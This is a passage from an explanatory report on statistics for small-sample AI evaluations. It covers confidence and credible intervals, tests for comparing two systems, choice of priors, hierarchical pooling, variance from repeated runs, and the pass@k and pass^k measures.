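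A simulation tested the intervals on 100 true success probabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, with 200 sets of results for each probability at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). It measured how often each kind of interval contained the true value, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. In small samples, Wald intervals contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence level. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals stayed close to their stated levels even with three questions, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

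In an exact calculation for this design, the 95% Wald interval covers the true p about 50% of the time on average with three questions and 77% with ten. With three questions, the four possible results (zero to three successes) are equally likely when every p is equally likely, so half of the samples are all successes or all failures. In those samples the Wald interval shrinks to a point and misses the true p.

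The bootstrap did badly too. To use it, an analyst draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled scores. If all ten trials succeeded, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

The simulation's design favours the Bayesian intervals. Its true values were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the intervals use as a prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested true values drawn from other distributions and values fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly as the sample grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results do not depend on such a match.

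The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller states that his method needs a large number of questions, and the benchmarks in his examples have 164 to 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that the alternatives take no more effort and do no worse in large samples, which leaves little reason to use the Wald interval for a success rate at any sample size. The sharp drop in coverage at 592 trials when p is 0.005 supports this argument by showing that no fixed number of questions makes the Wald interval safe.

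Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. For pass-or-fail scores, Arawjo simulated twelve success probabilities between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions of each case. The average coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

| Trials | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson |
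|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

These averages make the Wald interval look especially bad because seven of the twelve success probabilities lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where it performs worst. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the Wald interval's coverage was 84.9% with 15 trials and 94.9% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed at about 96% across sample sizes. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and warns against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100.

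The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials, so it would return nothing for 3 successes in 10 trials. Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at about that size without losing the ability to detect real differences. The cutoff seems too strict for a single success rate. The Wilson interval's exact coverage is acceptable with ten trials, and reporting "11% to 60%" is more useful than reporting nothing, which is still better than reporting only the 30% score.

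### Comparing two systems

In AISI's tests, the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints are equally good, taking the total of nine successes as given. Under that assumption, the successes are equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, which allows 167,960 arrangements. The newer checkpoint gets six or more successes in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%. Doubling that share to include equally large gaps in the other direction gives a 37% chance, or a two-sided p-value of 0.37.

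Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The newer version would have needed to score 9 of 10 to differ significantly from the older version's 3 of 10, since 8 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.07.

A p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the versions are equal. The Wald interval for the difference runs from −12 to +72 percentage points. A better method by Robert Newcombe, which combines the endpoints of the two Wilson intervals, gives −12 to +60. Both intervals include zero, but they also include improvements of more than 50 points. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for such differences, partly because common software libraries lacked Newcombe's method.

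Checking whether the two systems' error bars overlap is a poor substitute for these calculations. The standard error of the difference is √(0.145² + 0.155²), or 21 points, which is less than the 30 points from adding the two standard errors. Two intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is significant.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the two versions' true success probabilities are 30% and 60%. With ten trials each, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Even for 30% against 90%, it would do so only about two-thirds of the time. At this sample size, one should usually expect no significant difference, even if the newer model is much better.

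Miller advises working out the necessary number of trials before running an evaluation. For two systems that each make repeated attempts at a single task, his formula reduces to

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of trials per system. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For 30% against 60%,

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.09 = 39.2,

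or 40 trials per system. Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its false-positive rate is below the stated 5%, and it needs nearer to 50. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the requirement, so telling 30% from 45% takes about 160 trials per system. The cost adds up quickly for long tasks. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's harder simulation, two sets of 40 would cost about $13,000.

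### Paired comparisons

When two systems attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can often detect a difference with fewer trials by comparing them task by task. Task difficulty affects both scores, and taking the difference on each task removes this shared variation, though not the random variation between runs of the same system. In Miller's notation, the variance of the estimated difference falls by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two systems' success probabilities on a task and the covariance measures how much they vary together.

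Suppose two systems try the same ten tasks once each, and the weaker system solves three while the stronger solves six. If the stronger system solves the same three tasks as the weaker one and three more, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 15 percentage points. If it instead solves six tasks that the weaker one failed and fails the three that the weaker one solved, the standard error is 30 percentage points. The total scores are the same in both cases, so others can calculate this standard error only if evaluators publish the results for each task.

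For paired pass-or-fail results, the usual test is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks where the two systems disagree. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. With three disagreements that all favour the stronger system, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. The exact test is very conservative in small samples. A variant called the mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives 0.125. When all the disagreements favour the same system, the exact test needs six to reach significance at the 0.05 level and the mid-p needs five.

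Arawjo compared these tests in simulations with 20 to 100 tasks. When there was no real difference, the exact version raised a false alarm 1.0% of the time and the mid-p 1.9%, both well under the permitted 5%. When there was a small or moderate difference, the exact version detected it 28% of the time and the mid-p 33%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p.

For an interval around the paired difference, Arawjo prefers a method by Bonett and Price to the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues propose. Bonett and Price add one to each of the two counts of disagreements and then use a Wald-type formula. With disagreements on three of ten tasks, all in the same direction, the interval is −9 to +59 points. In Arawjo's simulations, this method's coverage averaged 97.9% and was 91.7% in the worst case, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. The advantage is modest, and the Bayesian method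 detected real differences slightly more often (24% of the time against 20%). The ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged only 78%.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed most when the two systems tend to succeed on the same ones. If the stronger system solves every task that the weaker one solves, about 20 shared tasks are enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with 80% power, compared with 40 if their results are unrelated. Pairing doesn't help with The Last Ones, where both checkpoints repeatedly attempted a single task. There is no natural way to pair one checkpoint's attempts with the other's, so the only way to make that comparison more precise is to run more attempts.

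## Bayesian estimates, priors and predictions

An evaluator has to start with a prior distribution over the success probability p and update it with the results to calculate how likely p is to lie in a given range. For pass-or-fail trials, the calculation is short and also produces a forecast of future trials.

### Updating a beta prior

The beta distribution Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

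p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

for p between 0 and 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. If s of n trials succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to p^s · (1 − p)^(n−s). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two:

p^(a+s−1) · (1 − p)^(b+n−s−1).

This is the density of Beta(a + s, b + n − s), so updating means adding the successes to a and the failures to b. The result is the same whether the evaluator updates after every trial or once at the end.

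The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and 3 successes in 10 trials update it to Beta(4, 8). Whether it expresses ignorance depends on the quantity in question, because if all values of p are equally likely, then all values of p², the chance of two successes in a row, are not. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whichever quantity one starts from. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail trials, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

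An informative prior uses other evidence. Suppose an earlier version of the system succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts at the same task. If the two versions were equally capable, an evaluator could start from the uniform prior and count all 20 attempts to get Beta(3, 19). But a new version probably differs from the old one, so the old results should count for less. The evaluator might judge that each old attempt is worth half a trial, which adds 1 success and 9 failures and gives Beta(2, 10). *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which provides Bayesian formulas for pass-or-fail and graded scores, allows earlier evidence into the prior only "when justified".

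| Prior | Posterior after 3 of 10 | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(3.5, 7.5) | 32% | 9% to 61% |
| Earlier model, Beta(2, 10) | Beta(5, 17) | 23% | 8% to 42% |

Each interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed score, with a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the prior mean. That weight is 17% for the uniform prior and 55% for the earlier-model prior, so the earlier-model prior influences the estimate more than the ten new trials do.

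### Choosing a prior by imagining results

Few people can say directly what their prior is. Good suggests what he calls the device of imaginary results, in which you imagine the outcome of an experiment, ask what you would believe after it, and work back to what you must believe now. His example is a man who may be telepathic and tries to guess digits from 0 to 9. If telepathy would make him right every time, each correct guess multiplies the odds that he is telepathic by ten. If twenty correct guesses would persuade you that he is more likely telepathic than not, you must already give telepathy a probability above about 10^−20. If three would not, the probability you give it must be below about 10^−3.

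Two probability estimates from a forecaster are enough to determine a Beta(a, b) prior. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 20% chance of success on its first attempt, and says that five successes in five attempts would raise the chance of success on the next attempt to 60%. Then a/(a + b) = 0.2 and (a + 5)/(a + b + 5) = 0.6, so a = 1 and b = 4. After 3 successes in 10 trials, this forecaster's posterior is Beta(4, 11), with a mean of 27%.

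The forecaster can test the prior with a third imaginary result. Under Beta(1, 4), ten failures in a row would lower the forecast to 1/15, or 7%. If the forecaster would still say 15%, no beta prior fits all three answers, so either at least one answer has to change or the forecaster needs a different kind of prior. For example, someone may think that a safeguard either blocks a task completely or leaves the system succeeding about 40% of the time. One success would rule out the first possibility, and further successes would then hardly change the forecast, a pattern that no beta prior can produce.

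An evaluator can also calculate how probable each score is under a given prior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends these "prior predictive checks". For ten trials, the uniform prior gives every score from 0 to 10 successes the same probability, 1/11. The Jeffreys prior gives a 35% chance that the trials all succeed or all fail, and the earlier-model prior gives a 26% chance of three or more successes. If a prior's probabilities seem implausible, the evaluator should revise it before running the trials.

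### The objection that the prior decides the answer

With ten trials, an evaluator can move the estimate from 33% to 23% by switching from the uniform prior to the earlier-model prior. A developer who wanted a low figure for a dangerous capability could choose the earlier-model prior for that reason. Luettgau and colleagues concede that the choice of prior gives researchers extra freedom. Like Good, they want researchers to state the prior openly. They add that evaluators usually know something in advance, such as how hard the task is or how related models performed. They therefore consider a uniform prior often unreasonable, and prefer mildly informative priors that the data can easily overturn.

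A sensitivity analysis shows readers how much the prior matters by repeating the calculation with several defensible priors and checking which conclusions hold under all of them. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the probability that p exceeds 10% is 98% under the uniform prior, 97% under the Jeffreys prior and 95% under the earlier-model prior. The probability that p exceeds 50% is 11%, 10% and 0.4%, respectively. These ten trials are therefore enough to conclude, under all three priors, that the system probably succeeds more than 10% of the time. An evaluator can dismiss a success rate above 50% only if the earlier model's results are relevant enough, and has to argue for that relevance separately.

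Even ten trials can discredit some priors. The enthusiast's prior, worth 9 successes and 1 failure, gave three or fewer successes only a 0.24% chance, which is good reason to abandon it instead of updating it. The sceptic has less reason to abandon a prior worth 1 success and 9 failures, which gave three or more successes a 12% chance. This check narrows the range of reasonable forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the sceptic's 20% or the uniform prior's 33% is better.

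### Forecasting the next ten trials

The rule of succession covers only the next trial. To forecast several, an evaluator calculates the binomial probability of each result for every possible p and averages over the posterior. The outcome is called the predictive distribution. With the uniform prior and 3 successes in 10, the posterior density is [11!/(3! 7!)] · p³(1 − p)⁷, so the probability of k successes in the next ten trials is

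P(k) = [10!/(k!(10 − k)!)] · [11!/(3! 7!)] · ∫ p^(k+3) (1 − p)^(17−k) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and equals (k + 3)!(17 − k)!/21!. For k = 0, most of the factors cancel, leaving (11 × 10 × 9 × 8)/(21 × 20 × 19 × 18), or 5.5%. The plug-in forecast gives 0.7^10, or 2.8%.

| Successes in the next 10 trials | Predictive distribution | Plug-in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
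| 1 or 2 | 31.2% | 35.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 36.5% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 10.3% |
| 6 or more | 14.2% | 4.7% |

The predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 1.9 successes, compared with 1.4 for the plug-in forecast. Its variance is the sum of 2.05 from chance variation in the ten future trials (10 times the posterior mean of p(1 − p)) and 1.71 from uncertainty about p (100 times the posterior variance of p). The first part grows in proportion to the number of future trials, but the second grows with the square of that number, so for the next hundred trials the standard deviation is 13.8 successes, three times the plug-in figure of 4.6.

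The difference affects how to interpret Mythos Preview's rise from 3 successes in April to 6 in May on The Last Ones. If p were exactly 0.3, an unchanged model would have less than a 5% chance of scoring six or more, so the May score might seem clear evidence of improvement. Under the predictive distribution the chance is 14%, so the score is much less surprising.

### Partial pooling

Evaluations often cover several groups of tasks with only a few trials in each. Estimating each group separately makes every estimate noisy, while combining all the trials hides any real differences between groups. A hierarchical model compromises by treating the groups' success probabilities as draws from a shared distribution, which is estimated from the data. Each group's estimate then moves part of the way towards the overall mean, an effect called partial pooling or shrinkage.

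Suppose a system succeeds in 3 of 10, 5 of 10 and 7 of 10 trials on three groups of tasks. Let each group's success probability come from Beta(κm, κ(1 − m)), where m is the overall mean and κ measures how alike the groups are. With n trials per group, the variance between the groups' scores should be

[m(1 − m)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)].

The three scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Chance alone would give a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025. Solving 0.04 = 0.025 × [1 + 9/(κ + 1)] gives κ = 14, so the estimated shared distribution is Beta(7, 7). This distribution is the prior for each group.

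| Result | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate | One rate for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10/24 = 42% | 50% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 12/24 = 50% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 14/24 = 58% | 50% |

The first group's estimate also uses data from the other two, so its 95% credible interval is 23% to 61%, narrower than the 11% to 61% under a uniform prior. The model's forecast for a fourth, untested group from the same population is Beta(7, 7), which has a 95% interval of 25% to 75%.

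This shortcut treats m and κ as known, which makes the intervals too narrow. Three groups provide little information about κ. Even if all three success probabilities were exactly one half, scores at least this spread out would occur about a quarter of the time. The first group's estimate would be 33% with κ = 2 and close to 50% with a very large κ. A full hierarchical model also puts priors on m and κ and averages over their plausible values. Bowyer and colleagues use such a model for clustered questions. In their simulations with few clusters, intervals based on the central limit theorem had poor coverage even with Miller's correction for clustering.

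Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one group to be harder than another. AISI's cyber tests would violate this assumption. Pulling the first Mythos version's 0% on Cooling Tower towards its 73% on expert-level puzzles would credit Mythos with an ability it had not shown. A hierarchical model pools less when scores differ this much, but including known differences in difficulty in the model is safer.

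Evaluators also have to decide which tasks to group together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2025) grouped prompts by text similarity and assumed a single success probability within each group, with a uniform prior. On four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models, this reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. The estimates were sensitive to the priors only when the priors were particularly informative.

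How the prompts were grouped mattered more. For one model and one type of attack, grouping them by two different measures of similarity gave estimated success rates of 26% and 25%, with intervals no more than four points wide. Grouping them by human labels gave 20%, which was outside both intervals. The intervals evidently left out much of the uncertainty about how to group the prompts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) applied partial pooling to a small sample from a randomised trial. The trial compared novices who had a language model with a group who had the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks, and used cross-validation to test how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On that basis, they selected a pooled model that also allowed for each participant's skill.

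### HiBayES

HiBayES is AISI's software and method for applying hierarchical models to AI evaluations. It models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of the effects of factors such as the system, the task's difficulty and the amount of reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on three problems.

A hierarchical model can summarise one system's performance on unequal amounts of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The average over all the questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains. This keeps a benchmark's size from determining its importance, but equal weights predict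 average performance in deployment only if people use the system equally for coding and reasoning.

The second problem is to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two in each domain. The hierarchical model and conventional t-tests both showed differences on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a reading benchmark. This agreement is expected because each of these benchmarks has at least a thousand questions, so the prior has little influence.

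The third problem is closer to the case of ten attempts at a hard task. Four AI models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten repeats per task. Two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort, and the four models completed 11,650 runs in total. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability drawn from a beta distribution, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, also found that a beta-binomial model fits much better than a binomial one on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the agent benchmark Toolathlon.

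Luettgau and colleagues argue that shrinkage lets evaluators generalise more confidently beyond the test, including to deployment. The argument is sound for new tasks that resemble the tested ones, but none of their three demonstrations compares a prediction with deployment results. UK AISI's own summary, *HiBayES*, lists predicting real-world results from automated benchmarks as a possible future use.

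Later work has mostly tested whether hierarchical estimates are stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, as the amount of data varied, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability does not establish accuracy, since a strong prior makes any estimate stable. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses HiBayES to check whether stopping an evaluation early changes its conclusions, by comparing the first part of a 2,000-trial run with the whole run. Because the whole run includes the first part, the two would agree to some extent even if stopping early were a bad idea.

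One of the HiBayES decision rules is unsafe with few trials. It treats two systems as equivalent when one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. By this rule, a system with 3 successes in 10 trials (credible interval 11% to 61%) is equivalent to one with 300 in 1,000 (27% to 33%), although the first could easily have a true success rate of 50%. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should decide how large a difference would matter, then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

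### Using other models as a reference

An evaluator can use other models' results on the same questions instead of pooling across tasks. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent study, tested six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions. These "anchor" models, whose success rates ranged from 14% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 82% (o1), divided the scale of ability into seven intervals.

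The method then calculates the probability that a new model belongs in each interval. The prior probability of an interval is proportional to its width. The method assumes that a model in a given interval has a chance of answering each question correctly equal to the average success rate, on that question, of the two anchors on either side of the interval. Multiplying the probabilities of the new model's answers over all the questions gives the likelihood, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior. A correct answer to a question that only strong anchors can solve therefore counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one.

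Xiao and colleagues placed five other models on this scale. With all 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, each model's most likely interval still had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the probability for DeepSeek-R1's most likely interval was below 50%. The method also separated models with similar average scores. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B both answered 65% of 20 questions correctly, but the sets of questions they got right differed.

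It is hard to tell whether these finer distinctions are correct, because the study had no independent ranking to check them against. Each smaller test used only the first questions on a fixed list, so a different 20 questions might have given different results. The method also assumes that ability is a single quantity and that answers to different questions are independent once the interval is known. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that related questions would break the second assumption, and that new kinds of models may not fit the order of the anchors.

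The anchors' success rates are plug-in estimates from ten trials. If an anchor failed a question all ten times, the method sets its success probability at 1%, whereas the rule of succession would give 8%. One correct answer to such a question can therefore count too heavily against the intervals next to that anchor. The method also produces a rank, not a success rate. The researchers selected questions that at least one but no more than half of a set of recent models could answer. This helps to distinguish between models but makes the questions unrepresentative of ordinary use.

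### When Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree

For 3 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives an interval of 11% to 61%, almost the same as Wilson's 11% to 60%. For 300 successes in 1,000, the uniform prior, the earlier-model prior and Wilson's method all give 27% to 33%. The Clopper-Pearson interval also comes from beta distributions. For 3 of 10, its lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(3, 8) and its upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(4, 7), both slightly more extreme than the uniform prior's posterior, Beta(4, 8). Bowyer and colleagues note that the uniform prior shrinks the overly wide Clopper-Pearson interval.

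Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ when the prior is informative and there are few trials. They can also differ at extreme scores, even with priors meant to express ignorance. After 0 successes in 10 trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is 28% with either the uniform prior or Wilson's formula, but 22% with the Jeffreys prior.

The two approaches also measure different things when comparing systems. For the two Mythos checkpoints, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37. With separate uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90%. These results are compatible because the p-value is how often equally good systems would differ by at least this much. But the 90% figure depends on treating the old checkpoint's results as irrelevant to the new one's success rate. A prior that gave more weight to two versions of one model performing similarly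 would make a large improvement less likely.

Frequentist results also depend on the rule for ending an evaluation. Suppose one team planned ten trials and got three successes, while another ran trials until the third success, which came on the tenth. If p were 0.5, the first team would see three or fewer successes 17% of the time, and the second would need ten or more trials 9% of the time. The two teams therefore get different p-values from the same results. With a uniform prior, both get the posterior Beta(4, 8), because a stopping rule that depends only on the observed results does not affect the posterior. The Jeffreys prior is an exception, since its formula depends on the sampling plan. This helps evaluators who stop expensive tests early, provided they report every trial.

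Arawjo chose frequentist methods for the evalstats package but concedes that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. Arawjo thinks the choice matters less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty. The numbers support this view for a single success rate with a weak prior. The choice matters more when an evaluator has relevant earlier results, wants to pool several small groups or needs to forecast future trials.

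## Differences between tasks and repeated attempts

Suppose a system succeeds in 30 of 100 trials. The binomial standard error is 4.6 percentage points whether the trials were 100 attempts at one task or single attempts at 100 different tasks, but the two scores measure different things. The score from one task doesn't measure the system's performance on other tasks. If the system attempts each of 100 tasks only once, we can't tell whether it always solves 30 of them and never the other 70, or solves each of them 30% of the time.

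### Two parts of the variance

Let the success probabilities of the tasks in a pool have mean μ and variance τ², and let σ² be the pool's average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. If an evaluator draws J tasks at random and makes K attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is

τ²/J + σ²/(JK).

The between-task part, τ²/J, shrinks only when the evaluator adds tasks, while the within-task part, σ²/(JK), shrinks with the total number of attempts. For pass-or-fail trials, τ² and σ² add up to μ(1 − μ), so with one attempt per task the formula reduces to the binomial formula.

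Take a pool with an average success probability of 30% and a standard deviation between tasks of 30 points. Then τ² is 0.09 and σ² is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. An evaluator who can afford 100 attempts could divide them in several ways:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of the average | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 points | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.5 points | 70 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.5 points | 37 |
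| 10 | 10 | 10.1 points | 21 |
| 1 | 100 | 30.2 points | 2.3 |

The effective sample size is the number of single attempts at different tasks that would give the same standard error. With J tasks and K attempts at each, it is

JK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, here 0.43. If AISI's 70 short cyber tasks varied this much, its 350 attempts would be worth about 129 independent ones. And if The Last Ones came from such a pool, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts would estimate the pool's average with a standard error of 32 points instead of 14.

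If new tasks cost nothing, attempting many tasks once each would give the most precise average, but someone has to write and check each task. If preparing a task costs c times as much as one attempt, the best number of attempts per task is √(cσ²/τ²). For example, if a task costs $300 to prepare and an attempt costs $10, c is 30 and the formula gives about six attempts. With $10,800, the evaluator could prepare 30 tasks and attempt each six times, for a standard error of 6.1 points. On the same budget, the standard error would be 7.9 points with 34 tasks attempted once each, or 7.2 points with 18 tasks attempted 30 times each.

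Miller calculates how much repeated attempts help when success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts at each question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats help more in a paired comparison of two models, because pairing has already removed some of the between-task variance. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that the evaluation can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

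Someone who cares only about the tasks in the evaluation can leave variation between tasks out of the error bar, but a deployment forecast needs to include it because users will bring other tasks.

### Related questions

Different questions can also be related. Several may concern the same passage of text, for instance, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get them all wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding a term to the ordinary variance:

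SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. When the answers to a cluster's questions tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

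In 2024, Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors gives the effective sample size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
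| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent evidence. MGSM has ten versions of each of its 250 problems, each in a different language, and together the ten provide about as much evidence as three independent questions.

The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software package that calculates these errors, attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same question, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about shared passages. The formula works for repeated attempts if each task counts as a cluster, but it needs many clusters. For ten attempts at a single task, adding the extra term to the binomial variance gives a total of zero, because deviations from the mean cancel within a single cluster. An evaluator who relied on that result would report 3 successes in 10 as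 an estimate for the whole pool with no sampling error.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same tasks are attempted repeatedly. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check the solutions. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a developer who ran each system once could easily mistake a chance difference of two or three points for an improvement.

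One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% on one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula for 500 trials gives a larger figure, 2.1 points, because it includes variation between tasks, while the runs all use the same tasks. Comparing the squares of the two figures suggests that about half the variance in this case comes from differences between tasks. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the error for these 500 tasks to about 0.5 points, but for the wider population of similar tasks it only falls from 2.1 to about 1.6.

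Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting one point takes 36. These run counts apply only to the fixed benchmark. Showing that one system is better at software work in general also requires more tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most probable token, did not make the runs identical or even reduce their spread. Small numerical differences in the computation remain and can grow. In one pair of these runs, a model produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run, the model looked for the relevant code in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

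Miller advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can change what the evaluation measures. If a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns each probability into 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature zero can also change the average score. On the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

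A model's overall score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 ran a coding benchmark five times with the same setup, and its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. On *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of 107 operations-research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. Those figures may understate the variation, since the researchers chose one of the three runs because it was close to their main published result.

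Results seem especially likely to vary between attempts on long tasks with many decisions. For example, in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel workflow three times and scored zero on one attempt. The paper reports that results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studies such variation closely, using 52 runs per pairing on a single task. That is enough to describe the spread on that task well, but a single task can't show how much the spread differs between tasks.

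### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks, and pass^k is the average chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, these chances are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, respectively. Both measures equal the average success rate when k is 1.

Two systems can have the same 80% average success rate in different ways. System A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while System B always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

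| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 0.8^8 = 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 1 − 0.2^8 ≈ 100% | 80% |

No evaluator could tell these systems apart with one attempt per task. A second attempt at each task would be enough, because System A would succeed once and fail once on about 32% of tasks, while System B would never do so.

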